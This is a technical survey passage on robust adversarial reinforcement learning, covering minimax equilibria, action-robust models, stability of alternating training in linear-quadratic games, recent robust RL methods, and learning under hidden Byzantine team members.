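A protagonist that looks only at the current state keeps its guarantee even if the adversary bases its choices on everything that has happened. Farina explains that the equality holds whether the players choose among all policies or only among stationary ones. When a frozen stationary policy is tested, the adversary faces a Markov decision process, so some stationary deterministic attack does at least as much damage as any other. A newly trained adversary needs neither memory nor randomness to carry out that attack.

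The equality also means that all equilibria have the same value. At an equilibrium, the protagonist is playing its best reply to the adversary, so it earns at least the min-max value. The adversary is also playing its best reply, so the protagonist earns at most the max-min value. These two values are equal, so only one return is possible. A protagonist policy from one equilibrium and an adversary policy from another therefore also form an equilibrium, so the two sides don't have to agree on which one to play.

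In cooperative games, by contrast, equilibria can have different values, as the earlier example with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4 showed. Farina gives a proof that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, with any number of players and any rewards, but it establishes only existence. Garrido-Merchán explains why replacing the matrix value in Shapley's operator with "the value of a Nash equilibrium" fails. There may be several such values, so all the players need the same rule for choosing one. Even with such a rule, a small change in the matrix can cause a large change in the chosen value, so the contraction argument fails.

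### From pushes to hijacked actions

RARL's adversary applies forces separately from the protagonist's actions, and a designer has to decide where those forces act. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead has the adversary disturb the protagonist's own actions. It defines two models, each with a single number α between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's strength. At α = 0, both are ordinary Markov decision processes.

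In the probabilistic model, the adversary sometimes takes over completely. At each step, the environment executes the protagonist's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α. If π and ν are their policies, the executed action a has the distribution

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

In the noisy model, the adversary always interferes, but only partly. If the protagonist chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the environment executes the weighted sum

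$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b.$$

Suppose α = 0.1 and a steering command runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The protagonist steers fully right and the adversary steers fully left. In the probabilistic model, the vehicle turns fully right nine times in ten and fully left once in ten. In the noisy model, the steering command is always 0.8.

Tessler and colleagues associate the probabilistic model with abrupt events, such as someone shoving a robot, and the noisy model with a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. The noisy model makes sense only if a blend of two actions is itself an action, as it is for motor commands but not for a choice between two doors, while the probabilistic model works in both cases.

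The probabilistic model is also a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set of models, one for each policy the adversary could follow. A designer therefore only has to choose α, not describe the whole set. However, the set contains only the errors that a wrong action could produce. It leaves out, for example, the risk that a bridge will collapse under a robot whatever the robot does.

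Both models are closer than RARL to the problem of a compromised teammate, because the adversary acts through the same controls as the defender. But a hostile teammate chooses one member's part of the joint action throughout the episode, while the probabilistic adversary takes over the whole action at random moments.

### When the protagonist needs to randomise

In the probabilistic model, the protagonist has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The reason is that each step's reward depends on one side's action or the other's, never on both together. Write f(a) for the reward of executing action a plus the discounted value of what follows. If the protagonist picks a and the adversary picks b, the matrix entry is

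$$(1-\alpha)\,f(a)+\alpha\,f(b).$$

The action that maximises f is best for the protagonist whatever b is, and the action that minimises f is best for the adversary whatever a is. Neither player gains by being unpredictable, and the adversary gains nothing by seeing the protagonist's choice first.

The protagonist still has to take the adversary into account, because f includes the danger of later hijackings. Suppose a robot can take a ledge or a road. On the ledge, the right action gives a reward of 10 and the worst one, stepping off, gives −100. On the road, the corresponding rewards are 8 and 0. Without an adversary, the ledge is better. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and the road is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot should always choose the road and doesn't need to randomize.

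In the noisy model, the two actions combine before they take effect, and the protagonist may need to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state example in which actions run from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. The protagonist wants the result to be far from zero in either direction. With α = 0.2, the reward is

$$(0.8a+0.2b)^2=0.64a^2+0.32ab+0.04b^2.$$

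If the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0.6² = 0.36. No other fixed action guarantees more. If the protagonist chooses between 1 and −1 with a fair coin, the middle term averages to zero and the adversary's best choice is b = 0, which guarantees the protagonist an expected reward of 0.64.

The difference comes from the middle term, 0.32ab, which is positive when the two actions have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. This puts a small game of matching pennies inside the reward. Without randomisation, the order of moves matters again. A protagonist that commits first can guarantee only 0.36, while an adversary that commits first can't hold the reward below 0.64. Under the probabilistic model, the same reward gives 0.8a² + 0.2b². The protagonist plays 1, the adversary plays 0, and the value is 0.8 whether or not the players can randomise.

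A learning algorithm with deterministic policies can therefore represent the best policy in the probabilistic model, but may be unable to in the noisy model, however long it trains.

### Policy iteration and its speed

Value iteration improves a list of values. Policy iteration improves the policies themselves, which makes it a closer relative of RARL's alternating loop. Hoffman and Karp had offered a convergent algorithm for two-player games in 1966, and Tessler and colleagues build on that line of work. Their algorithm for the probabilistic model has a step size η between 0 and 1 and repeats three operations:

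1. Freeze the adversary, as in RARL, but compute the protagonist's exact best reply instead of running a set number of updates.
2. Using the values of the current pair of policies, find the action in each state that gives the lowest immediate reward plus discounted future value. These actions form a new attack.
3. Replace the adversary's policy with a mixture that follows the old policy with weight 1 − η and the new attack with weight η.

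If $v_k$ is the list of values after round k and v* is the solution, then

$$\|v_k-v^*\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*\|_\infty,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest error in any state. The factor has a simple explanation. The protagonist always plays its best reply, so $v_k$ is never below v*, and all the error comes from flaws in the adversary. The part of the adversary that stays the same, with weight 1 − η, may leave the error as it was. The new part, with weight η, reduces it by the factor γ, as in Shapley's operator.

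For γ = 0.99, the bound gives these numbers of rounds:

| Step size η | Factor per round | Rounds to halve the error | Rounds to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

A step size of 0.1 makes the guaranteed convergence ten times slower, and each round includes solving a complete decision problem. Tessler and colleagues expect small steps to be less sensitive to errors, by analogy with a cautious single-agent method, but did not prove this. They point out that, unlike in the single-agent method, a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the protagonist's best reply.

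The counts are upper limits, and convergence can be much faster. The paper also contains a version of the algorithm for all zero-sum Markov games, with the same factor. Suppose we run it with η = 1 on repeated matching pennies, and the adversary starts by always showing heads. The protagonist's best reply earns 10. The adversary then solves the matrix game and switches to a fair coin, which brings the value to exactly 5 in one update.

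In that general version, the adversary's update has to solve a min-max problem in every state. If the adversary only chose its best reply to the protagonist's latest policy, both would keep switching between heads and tails forever. The noisy model needs this full min-max step, but the probabilistic model can avoid the cycling with a plain minimisation because the best attack there doesn't depend on the protagonist's current action.

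### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues then tried both models on MuJoCo robots, using neural networks in place of exact solutions. They started from DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, and added a second network for the adversary. The protagonist took several gradient steps for each one the adversary took. For the noisy model, this method was a heuristic, because the policies could not randomise and the training loop had no min-max step.

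They tuned the settings on Hopper, using five random seeds per setting and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. The tests had no adversary but used body masses that were not in the training data. The probabilistic model worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse outside that range. The noisy model was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change the results radically.

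Tessler and colleagues then tested both models on other robots, keeping α = 0.1 without further tuning. In most tasks, both models beat plain DDPG when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones, and also when nothing disturbed the robot. Neither model was consistently better than the other. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic model did worse than plain DDPG. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that an adversary of that strength prevented the robot from balancing the pole.

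Part of the benefit came from exploration. On Hopper, the probabilistic model beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to try out new actions, because the adversary's interruptions served the same purpose. Keeping the adversary's actions out of the training data, with the learning rule unchanged, eliminated the probabilistic model's advantage but preserved most of the noisy model's. Better returns in an undisturbed simulator are therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned to withstand attacks.

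Another experiment tested the equality of max-min and min-max directly. In the exact probabilistic algorithm, the two players can swap roles without losing the convergence guarantee. In the neural version, giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist lowered performance. Total training was the same, so the protagonist received fewer updates, and the drop could have come from that, from the stronger adversary, or from both.

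These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer algorithms have replaced DDPG. The two definitions and the convergence theorem don't depend on DDPG.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Shapley's argument treats the defender as one player, who can choose any probability distribution over the rows of the matrix. A team without shared randomness can't choose every distribution over its joint actions, so max-min is no longer guaranteed to equal min-max.

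To write down the matrix, the defender also has to know which actions the adversary controls and what they do, but it doesn't need to know the adversary's policy. In the models of Tessler and colleagues, this means knowing α.

The game must also be zero-sum. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) shows how uncertainty about the environment can break this condition. Suppose a pair of policies gives the protagonist 1 under one model of the environment and 3 under another. A cautious protagonist plans for a gain of 1, while an equally cautious adversary plans for a loss of 3, so the two values no longer sum to zero. Zhou and Wei keep the game zero-sum by always using the environment model that favors the adversary.

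Both players observe the state. The operator solves a separate matrix game for each state, and a player that doesn't know the state can't tell which solution to use. In Renault's version, the players also see each other's past actions.

Finally, the updates are exact. If each application of Shapley's operator has an error of up to ε, the total error can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times ε when γ = 0.99. This requirement can be relaxed in games small enough for the values to fit in a table. Littman's method replaces the exact averages with samples from play, and Garrido-Merchán credits a 1999 analysis by Szepesvári and Littman with proving that it converges in such games.

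For larger games, Zhou and Wei prove bounds on the learner's accumulated shortfall under extra conditions, such as values being linear in known features. Their algorithm sometimes makes one player deviate on purpose, because the data might otherwise never include the results of a deviation. But a small shortfall, as they define it, does not guarantee that the final pair of policies is close to an equilibrium. The contraction argument gives no guarantee when both players are neural networks that learn by gradient steps, as in RARL.

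## Why alternating training can diverge, and what stabilises it

Alternating training can fail even without neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, ran RARL's alternating loop on a problem with one state variable, where each player's policy is a single number and both players have exact gradients. The loop turned a working controller into one that let the state grow without limit. They also found a modified loop that provably converges.

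### A game with one number per player

In a linear-quadratic problem, the state changes linearly and the cost is a sum of squares. At each step the protagonist applies a control u, the adversary applies a disturbance w, and the state x changes to

$$x' = Ax + Bu + Cw$$

at a cost of

$$Qx^2 + R_u u^2 - R_w w^2.$$

The protagonist tries to minimise the total cost over an endless, undiscounted run, and the adversary tries to maximise it. The cost rises as the state moves away from zero and as the protagonist exerts more effort. The last term lowers the cost as the disturbance grows, which discourages large disturbances and so serves the same purpose as RARL's force cap. The equilibrium policies are linear, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find K and L.

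The paper's example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, $R_u$ = 1 and $R_w$ = 2.0736. Substituting the two policies gives

$$x' = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x, \qquad \text{cost per step} = (1 + K^2 - 2.0736L^2)\,x^2.$$

Without control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The system is stable, meaning the state shrinks toward zero, if the factor multiplying x is between −1 and 1. Without a disturbance, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 achieves this. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

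In this kind of game, every pair of stabilising policies at which both gradients vanish is an equilibrium, so training can't get stuck at a stabilising pair that isn't one. But the updates can still diverge before they reach an equilibrium.

### An attack with no upper limit

The controller K = −4.6 is stable when the adversary is L = 0, since the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each time step. But when Zhang and colleagues froze this controller and improved the adversary, L rose until the system became unstable, even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

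A calculation with the paper's numbers shows why. If the adversary pushes with a constant w = 1, the state settles at a size of 0.15/(1 − 0.63) = 0.405. The protagonist's penalty is then (1 + 4.6²) × 0.405², or about 3.64 per step, while the adversary's is only 2.07. The adversary gains the difference of 1.57 per step indefinitely, so its total gain has no upper limit and it has no best policy. With a linear policy, it gets the same effect by raising L towards 2.47, where the state hardly shrinks and the protagonist's penalty at each step still exceeds the adversary's.

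The adversary can do this whenever the peak gain from disturbance to cost,

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2.7+0.45K|},$$

exceeds 1.44, the square root of $R_w$. The peak gain compares the square root of the protagonist's cost with the size of the most damaging steady disturbance. If 2.7 + 0.45K is negative, that disturbance changes sign at every step.

| K | Factor applied to the undisturbed state | Peak gain | Adversary's best reply |
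|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 | None |
| −5.50 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 1.08 | L = 0.88 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | L = −2.56 |

Zhang and colleagues call a controller robustly stable if it passes this test, H-infinity control's limit on disturbance growth. In the example, K must lie between about −6.66 and −4.95, a much narrower range than ordinary stability allows.

### A defence that profits from instability

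A robustly stable start is still not enough for the alternating loop. From K = −6.6 and L = 0, a hundred updates bring the adversary to its best reply, L = −2.56. Now freeze the adversary there and improve the protagonist. The cost per step becomes

$$(K^2 - 12.6)\,x^2,$$

because the frozen adversary pays about 13.6x² at every step, whatever the protagonist does. Once K rises above −3.55, the cost is negative and the protagonist profits from each step. A larger state means a larger profit, so the protagonist relaxes its control and lets the state persist. As K approaches −2.92, the state stops shrinking and the total cost falls towards minus infinity. Without the adversary, a controller with K = −2.92 would let the state grow by 38% per step.

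Smaller steps only delay this outcome. The fault lies in giving the protagonist so many updates against an adversary that can't respond.

Neither failure can take exactly this form in the MuJoCo experiments of Pinto and colleagues. Episodes have a fixed length and the adversary's force is capped, so returns stay finite. The adversary's reward also includes no penalty for using force, so the protagonist has no such penalty to exploit. Milder versions of both failures are still possible. A robot may start out too weak to withstand the allowed forces, and a long block of updates against a frozen adversary may teach it habits that work only against that adversary.

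### The double loop

Zhang and colleagues stabilise training by solving the adversary's problem completely before every protagonist update. An inner loop improves L until it reaches the best reply to the current K. The outer loop then takes a single gradient step on K, and the inner loop starts again, for instance from L = 0. Each outer step therefore follows the gradient of the protagonist's worst-case cost, and the protagonist never trains for long against an outdated attack.

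Both loops use natural policy gradients, which correct the ordinary gradient for the size of the states that the system visits. The theorem requires a robustly stable initial K and an outer step size η of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\,\|R_u + B^{\top}\tilde{P}B\|},$$

where $\tilde{P}$ measures the worst-case cost of future states under the initial controller. Every later K is then robustly stable too, and K converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N in the number of outer steps N. The inner loop has a similar limit on its step size. It stays stable throughout, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

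In the example, the limit on η at K = −6.6 is about 0.018. One step of that size moves K to about −5.78 and lowers the peak gain from 1.37 to 0.98. The alternating loop moved K in the same direction from the same starting point, but it overshot the equilibrium because the adversary stayed frozen.

The proof assumes linear dynamics, exact gradients and a fully solved inner loop. In simulations, versions that needed less computation often worked from a robustly stable start, including one adversary update per protagonist update and even simultaneous updates with equal step sizes. However, some runs with several inner updates failed from such a start, and no theorem establishes when these shortcuts are safe.

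Finding a starting controller is a separate problem, because a designer may have only one that is stable but not robustly stable. Zhang and colleagues lowered the peak gain directly, by changing K slightly in each direction and moving it in whichever direction gave the smaller peak gain. Starting from K = −4.6, this brought the controller into the robustly stable range, and one-for-one alternation then converged. The method needs a way to measure the peak gain, and they left its theoretical guarantees to future work.

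Two papers extend the linear-quadratic theory. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) handles unknown dynamics by estimating A, B and C from data and accepting only models with a stabilising equilibrium. Its bound on accumulated losses assumes that the data keep covering all the system's modes. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) treats continuous time with random noise. It proves that an inner loop with a stabilising start never loses stability, under a condition on what can be inferred about the state from the cost.

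### Two learning speeds in finite games

A two-timescale update approximates the double loop with less computation. Both players update continually, but one has a much larger learning rate, so it stays close to a best response to the other's current policy.

Matching pennies shows how training can diverge when both players learn at equal rates. Let x and y be how far the protagonist's and the adversary's probabilities of heads are above 0.5. The protagonist wins if the coins match, so its expected reward is proportional to xy and the adversary's to −xy. A gradient step therefore changes x to, say, x + 0.1y and y to y − 0.1x. This raises x² + y² by 1% per round, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium until their probabilities reach 0 or 1.

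If the adversary learns much faster than the protagonist, it switches to always playing tails as soon as the protagonist favours heads, which pushes the protagonist's probability of playing heads back towards 0.5. The protagonist ends up staying near 0.5, while the adversary keeps switching between always heads and always tails.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proved that this approach works in finite zero-sum Markov games that have some chance of stopping at every step. Each player sees the state, the reward and its own action, but not the opponent's action. To bring the error below ε, the slow player uses a learning rate proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player uses one proportional to $\varepsilon^{6}$. Both take some random actions to explore. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially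 with 1/ε, the size of the game, the inverse of the stopping probability and a measure of how hard the important states are to reach.

These rates are not practical advice. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's learning rate is about 32,000 times the slow player's. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, so it gives the protagonist a near-optimal security value only if the adversary is the fast player. Several of the deep-learning implementations described earlier instead gave the protagonist more updates. The players also have to agree in advance on who will be slow. The bound applies to the average worst-case error over the run, so it holds for a policy picked at random from the run but not necessarily for the final policy.

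In 2021, it was an open problem whether the last policy converges when both players use the same constant learning rate. The extragradient method was a promising candidate. In it, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original position. In the matching pennies calculation, this lowers x² + y² by about 1% per round instead of raising it. Daskalakis and colleagues saw the method converge in random multi-state games but could not prove that it always does.

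Researchers have since made progress with finite games, though none of the results described here covers RARL's neural networks. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) credits work from 2021 and 2023 with convergence guarantees for the last policy when players have full information and receive a bonus for randomness. A 2023 result covers players who learn from a single run and see only their own rewards. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) cites another 2023 result, in which the error of the averaged policy falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates.

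### Changing the adversary's precision or speed

With neural networks, nobody can compute an exact best reply at every step. Some researchers still use the plain alternating loop, as Marquis and colleagues did for their aircraft controller. Others have modified the adversary or the critics, the networks that estimate an action's return and so steer both players' updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduced QARL, and *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the two-timescale idea. Wu and colleagues followed UACER with a second method, RACER, and *Taming the Adversary* proposed CoDRA.

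| Method | What it changes | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| QARL (2023) | How reliably the adversary picks its best attack | New adversary; changed masses and friction |
| MAGICS (2024) | The adversary's learning rate and the critic's gradient | Matches against adversaries from rival methods |
| UACER (2025) | How several critics combine into one estimate | New adversary; changed physics; drops during training |
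| RACER (2026) | The adversary's reward and the critics' disagreement | New adversary; changed physics |
| CoDRA (2026) | The adversary's objective | Constant pushes; changed masses |

QARL's adversary chooses each attack with probability proportional to exp(damage/α), where the temperature α sets how random the choice is. If two attacks would reduce the protagonist's return by 10 and 8, the adversary picks the more damaging one 55% of the time with α = 10, 88% with α = 1, and almost always with α = 0.1. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it only to levels at which the protagonist's return stays above a set minimum.

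QARL's average return over 15 MuJoCo tasks with altered physics was 48.7% higher than that of SAC without an adversary, compared with 10.1% higher for RARL. When Reddi and colleagues applied their schedule to the force cap instead of the temperature, the return was 3.3% below SAC's, so a gentle start is not enough by itself. QARL's advantage is also less secure than these averages suggest, because QARL did about as well as RARL against new adversaries in the later UACER tests.

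MAGICS makes the adversary learn faster than the protagonist by a fixed factor. It also changes the critic's gradient to account for how both players will respond when the critic changes. Wang and colleagues proved that training converges if it starts close enough to a strict local equilibrium, the factor is large enough and the critic's learning rate becomes small relative to the players'. The proof doesn't establish how good that equilibrium is or provide a way to start near one.

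Their experiments separate the two changes. The table averages each controller's results against three kinds of adversary, using SAC and a simpler algorithm, A2C:

| Task | Equal learning rates | Faster adversary only | Faster adversary and new critic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C (wins) | 57% | 38% | 74% |
| Pendulum, SAC (wins) | 67% | 64% | 70% |
| Half Cheetah, A2C (return) | 368 | 309 | 1,021 |
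| Half Cheetah, SAC (return) | 1,009 | 1,218 | 1,487 |

A faster adversary alone made the controller worse in three of the four cases, although the theory for finite games requires one. Most of the improvement came from the new critic gradient, which makes each gradient step take about 5.5 times as much computation with A2C, and 1.8 times as much with SAC, using an approximation.

### Steadier value estimates

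An adversary that keeps changing makes returns hard to predict, and errors in the critics then mislead both players. UACER gives each player several critics with different starting parameters and activation functions. Its estimate of an action's value is

$$\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where μ is the critics' average and σ is their standard deviation. The weight β starts at 1 and decays almost to zero. If five critics give 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the estimate is 11.6 early in training and close to 10 at the end. The early bonus encourages the players to try actions about which the critics disagree.

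UACER had the smallest drops in performance during training on three of four tasks. On the cartpole task, its average drop was 17%, against 56% for RARL. The exception was Cheetah-Run, where its average drop was 7.7%, slightly worse than RARL's 6.9%.

The theoretical support for UACER is weaker. Wu and colleagues prove that the critics' combined estimate approaches the true value, but they assume that every critic is correct on average, which is doubtful when an adversary distorts the data. Their proof also treats the average of a finite number of noisy critics as exactly equal to the true value. They also state that UACER inherits convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL, but the linear-quadratic example shows that RARL has no such guarantee.

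RACER keeps SAC's two critics and penalises large differences between their estimates. SAC uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating, so if the estimates are 10 and 4, it uses 4. When an adversary widens the gap between the estimates, using the lower one leads to persistent underestimation. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference, divided by the typical size of the estimates so that it works across tasks with different reward scales.

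Wu and colleagues tested four strengths of this penalty with five seeds per task. A weight of 0.0001 gave the best result on all four tasks. A weight of 0.001 did worse than no penalty on all four, but a weight of 0.01 did better than no penalty. The differences are mostly smaller than the spread between seeds, so this odd pattern may be partly noise.

### Discouraging destructive attacks

RACER's other change is to the adversary's reward, which becomes

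$$r_a = -(r_p + R(s)),$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and R(s) grows as the robot nears a fall. For a walker, R(s) might rise when the torso drops below a certain height. The adversary then earns less by keeping the robot on the ground. On Walker-Run, this version learned better than one with no risk term, while a version that encouraged attacks on an unsteady robot did much worse.

With this reward the game is no longer zero-sum, so an equilibrium of the training game need not have the best security value, which makes testing against a new adversary more important. RACER scored 300 on Walker-Run and 310 on Cheetah-Run, compared with 258 and 268 for RARL. On a balancing task, RACER, RARL and plain SAC all scored about 498. The RACER paper doesn't include the older method UACER among its baselines. UACER scored higher than RACER on both running tasks in the earlier tests, so RACER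 is not an improvement on it there.

CoDRA restrains the adversary by making force relatively expensive. Let $J_1$ be the protagonist's total discounted cost and $J_2$ the discounted sum of the squared forces. The adversary maximises the logarithm of $J_1/J_2$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{1}{J_1}\left(\nabla J_1 - \frac{J_1}{J_2}\nabla J_2\right).$$

This acts like the penalty $R_w w^2$ in the linear-quadratic game, except that its weight adjusts to the current ratio of cost to squared force. Doubling every force quadruples $J_2$, so the adversary benefits only if the protagonist's cost more than quadruples. The protagonist's gradient changes only in length. CoDRA has no H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio describes the current adversary, while the peak gain describes the worst one.

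*Taming the Adversary* tested CoDRA on two pendulum tasks with 20 random seeds, far more than most studies in this area use. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every level of force. Under a constant push of 4 units, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the five main baselines. Under a push of 6 units, beyond the training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA.

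CoDRA lost its advantage on a single pendulum, where its cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL. RARL also performed better under the largest push. A restrained adversary seems to help most where an unrestrained one would often knock the system over.

Another comparison replaced the learned adversary with random pushes. On the double pendulum, training with random pushes beat all the other baselines under test pushes of up to 2 units, and its average cost across changed masses was not statistically distinguishable from CoDRA's. Under a push of 2 units, however, its cost was 2.54, while CoDRA's was 0.62. Persistent disturbance of any kind therefore explains part of the benefit, and the learned adversary adds protection mainly against forces. All these tests used fixed pushes or altered masses, so they don't estimate worst-case performance, as testing against a newly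 trained adversary would.

*Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, argues that the adversary can be too weak, because a zero-sum attacker may stop improving and the robot then overfits to its attacks. The proposed attacker maximises the value of a separate reward for causing safety failures, minus the value of the robot's task. Like RACER, this method gives up the zero-sum game, but it makes falls more rewarding for the adversary, whereas RACER makes them less rewarding.

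## When the team does not know which member is hostile

When a team doesn't know which member is hostile, most of the single-agent theory still applies if one controller plans for every member. If the members decide separately, each has to form its own belief about the others, and the guarantees are much weaker.

### A hidden coalition inside a central plan

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) analyses the case with one controller. In its Byzantine team decision process, the controller sees the state and announces an action for every member. A fixed coalition of compromised members sees this plan and may replace its own part of it. The environment responds to the actions that the members carry out. The controller observes the reward and the next state, but not who belongs to the coalition or which actions the members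 carried out. Each episode lasts H steps, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of success under one replacement and 30% under another. By choosing between them at random, the coalition can produce any chance from 30% to 90%, but nothing outside that range. To the controller, this plan is an action with an uncertain outcome, like the earlier action A, whose probability of a good result lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

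Sun and Wang prove that this correspondence is exact. Every attack, however much it depends on past events, amounts to picking one outcome distribution from the range for each plan, and every such pick corresponds to a possible attack. The coalition can pick afresh for each state and plan because it has no limit on the number of replacements and makes no commitments. For a given coalition, the problem is therefore an (s,a)-rectangular robust Markov decision process, and dynamic programming solves it. Write B for the coalition, $a_{-B}$ for the honest members' part of plan a, and u for the coalition's replacement. The best guaranteed return from step h onwards is

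$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V_{h+1}(s')\;\big|\;s,\,(a_{-B},u)\,\big],$$

with a value of zero after the last step. Working backwards from there gives the best plan for every state and step.

Neither side needs to randomise, as in other (s,a)-rectangular problems and in the earlier model where an adversary sometimes hijacks a single agent. The coalition's best reply is the single most harmful replacement, since an average over several can't be worse than the worst of them. The controller can use a fixed plan for each state and step. Against such a controller, a coalition with a perfect memory does no more harm than one that looks only at the step, the state and the plan.

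### What the attacker sees before it acts

The attacker in this model is an insider. For example, in a task for two members, one of them compromised, each member chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The insider sees the honest member's choice and picks the other number, so the team earns 0. Choosing by coin toss doesn't help the honest member, because the insider sees the result before choosing.

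Against a blind attacker, the task is matching pennies. Any fixed plan still guarantees only 0, but tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of 1/2. (Sun and Wang use a version that pays for a mismatch, which is the same game with one member's labels swapped.)

A blind attacker makes the problem s-rectangular, because it must use the same probabilities against every plan in a given state. If it plays 1 with probability 0.7, it matches a planned 1 with probability 0.7 and a planned 0 with probability 0.3, and lowering either probability raises the other. The controller now has to solve a matrix game in each state, as in Shapley's operator, and may need to randomise.

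The attacker's information therefore matters as much as its power. A designer who assumes a blind attacker would expect a policy to earn 1/2 on the matching task, but the same policy earns 0 against an insider.

### When the culprit is fixed but unknown

The recursion for V contains the coalition B, which the controller isn't given. Sun and Wang define the optimal security value v* for the true coalition, so v* is the best guarantee available to a controller that is given which members are hostile.

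Planning against the worst possible culprit at every step would be far too cautious. Suppose a dispatcher hands ten parcels, one at a time, to either of two couriers, one of whom is hostile and may drop parcels. If the dispatcher knows which courier is hostile, all ten parcels can be delivered. Without knowing, the dispatcher can still guarantee nine deliveries by starting with either courier and switching permanently after the first drop. But a dispatcher who plans as if each parcel could go to the hostile courier, whichever courier is chosen, will find no plan that guarantees even one delivery.

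The last calculation treats the problem as rectangular across possible culprits, which lets the culprit change from step to step. If the culprit is fixed but unknown, the steps are linked, because the culprit must be the same at every one. The exact reduction therefore holds for each possible coalition separately, but not for all of them at once. The dispatcher also has to remember whether a courier has dropped a parcel, whereas the current state and step were enough against a known coalition.

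Sun and Wang avoid this problem by letting the controller learn over K episodes in which the coalition stays the same. The controller may then approach v* by trial and error. Their guarantee does not cover a coalition whose membership changes between episodes.

### Why good returns do not certify safety

Security regret measures how far the controller's policies fall short of the best guarantee. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode k, $W(\pi_k)$ its security value, and $m_k$ its expected return against the attack that actually took place. Then

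$$\underbrace{\sum_{k}\big[v^*-W(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{security regret}}=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\big[v^*-m_k\big]}_{\text{return regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k}\big[m_k-W(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

Suppose the best possible guarantee is 8, and the current policy guarantees only 5 but earns 9 because the coalition attacks weakly. The episode adds −1 to the return regret and 4 to the response gap, so the security regret grows by 3 even though the team earned more than the best guarantee. The response gap can't be negative, because the actual attack can't do more damage than the worst one. The controller can't observe the gap, because it depends on what a different attack would have done.

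In the courier example, suppose the hostile courier delivers every parcel during training. The dispatcher succeeds every time and learns nothing about whom to trust, however long training continues this way. If it gives a parcel to courier 1 with probability p, its guaranteed success rate is p if courier 2 is hostile and 1 − p if courier 1 is.

Sun and Wang prove that the difficulty remains even if everyone knows who is hostile. They construct two environments that each have one honest and one compromised member. The honest member chooses x and the compromised one chooses u, both either 0 or 1. In environment θ, which is also 0 or 1, the reward is

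$$r_\theta(x,u)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u=0 \text{ or } x=\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One can think of u = 1 as an attack, x as one of two precautions, and θ as the precaution that works. During training the compromised member always plays u = 0, so the reward is always 1 and the two environments produce identical data. The best guarantee is also 1, so return regret is zero.

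A policy that chooses x = 0 with probability p has a security value of p in environment 0 and 1 − p in environment 1. Its shortfalls in the two environments add up to 1 in every episode, and to K after K episodes. So for any learning algorithm, the team's expected security regret is at least K/2 in one of the environments, which is an average of at least 1/2 per episode however long training lasts.

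Good returns under the attacks seen so far therefore don't guarantee worst-case safety. Littman's soccer experiments had already suggested this. The proof shows that the problem isn't just a weakness of particular algorithms. The same problem arises without a team, when a lone protagonist faces an unfamiliar opponent.

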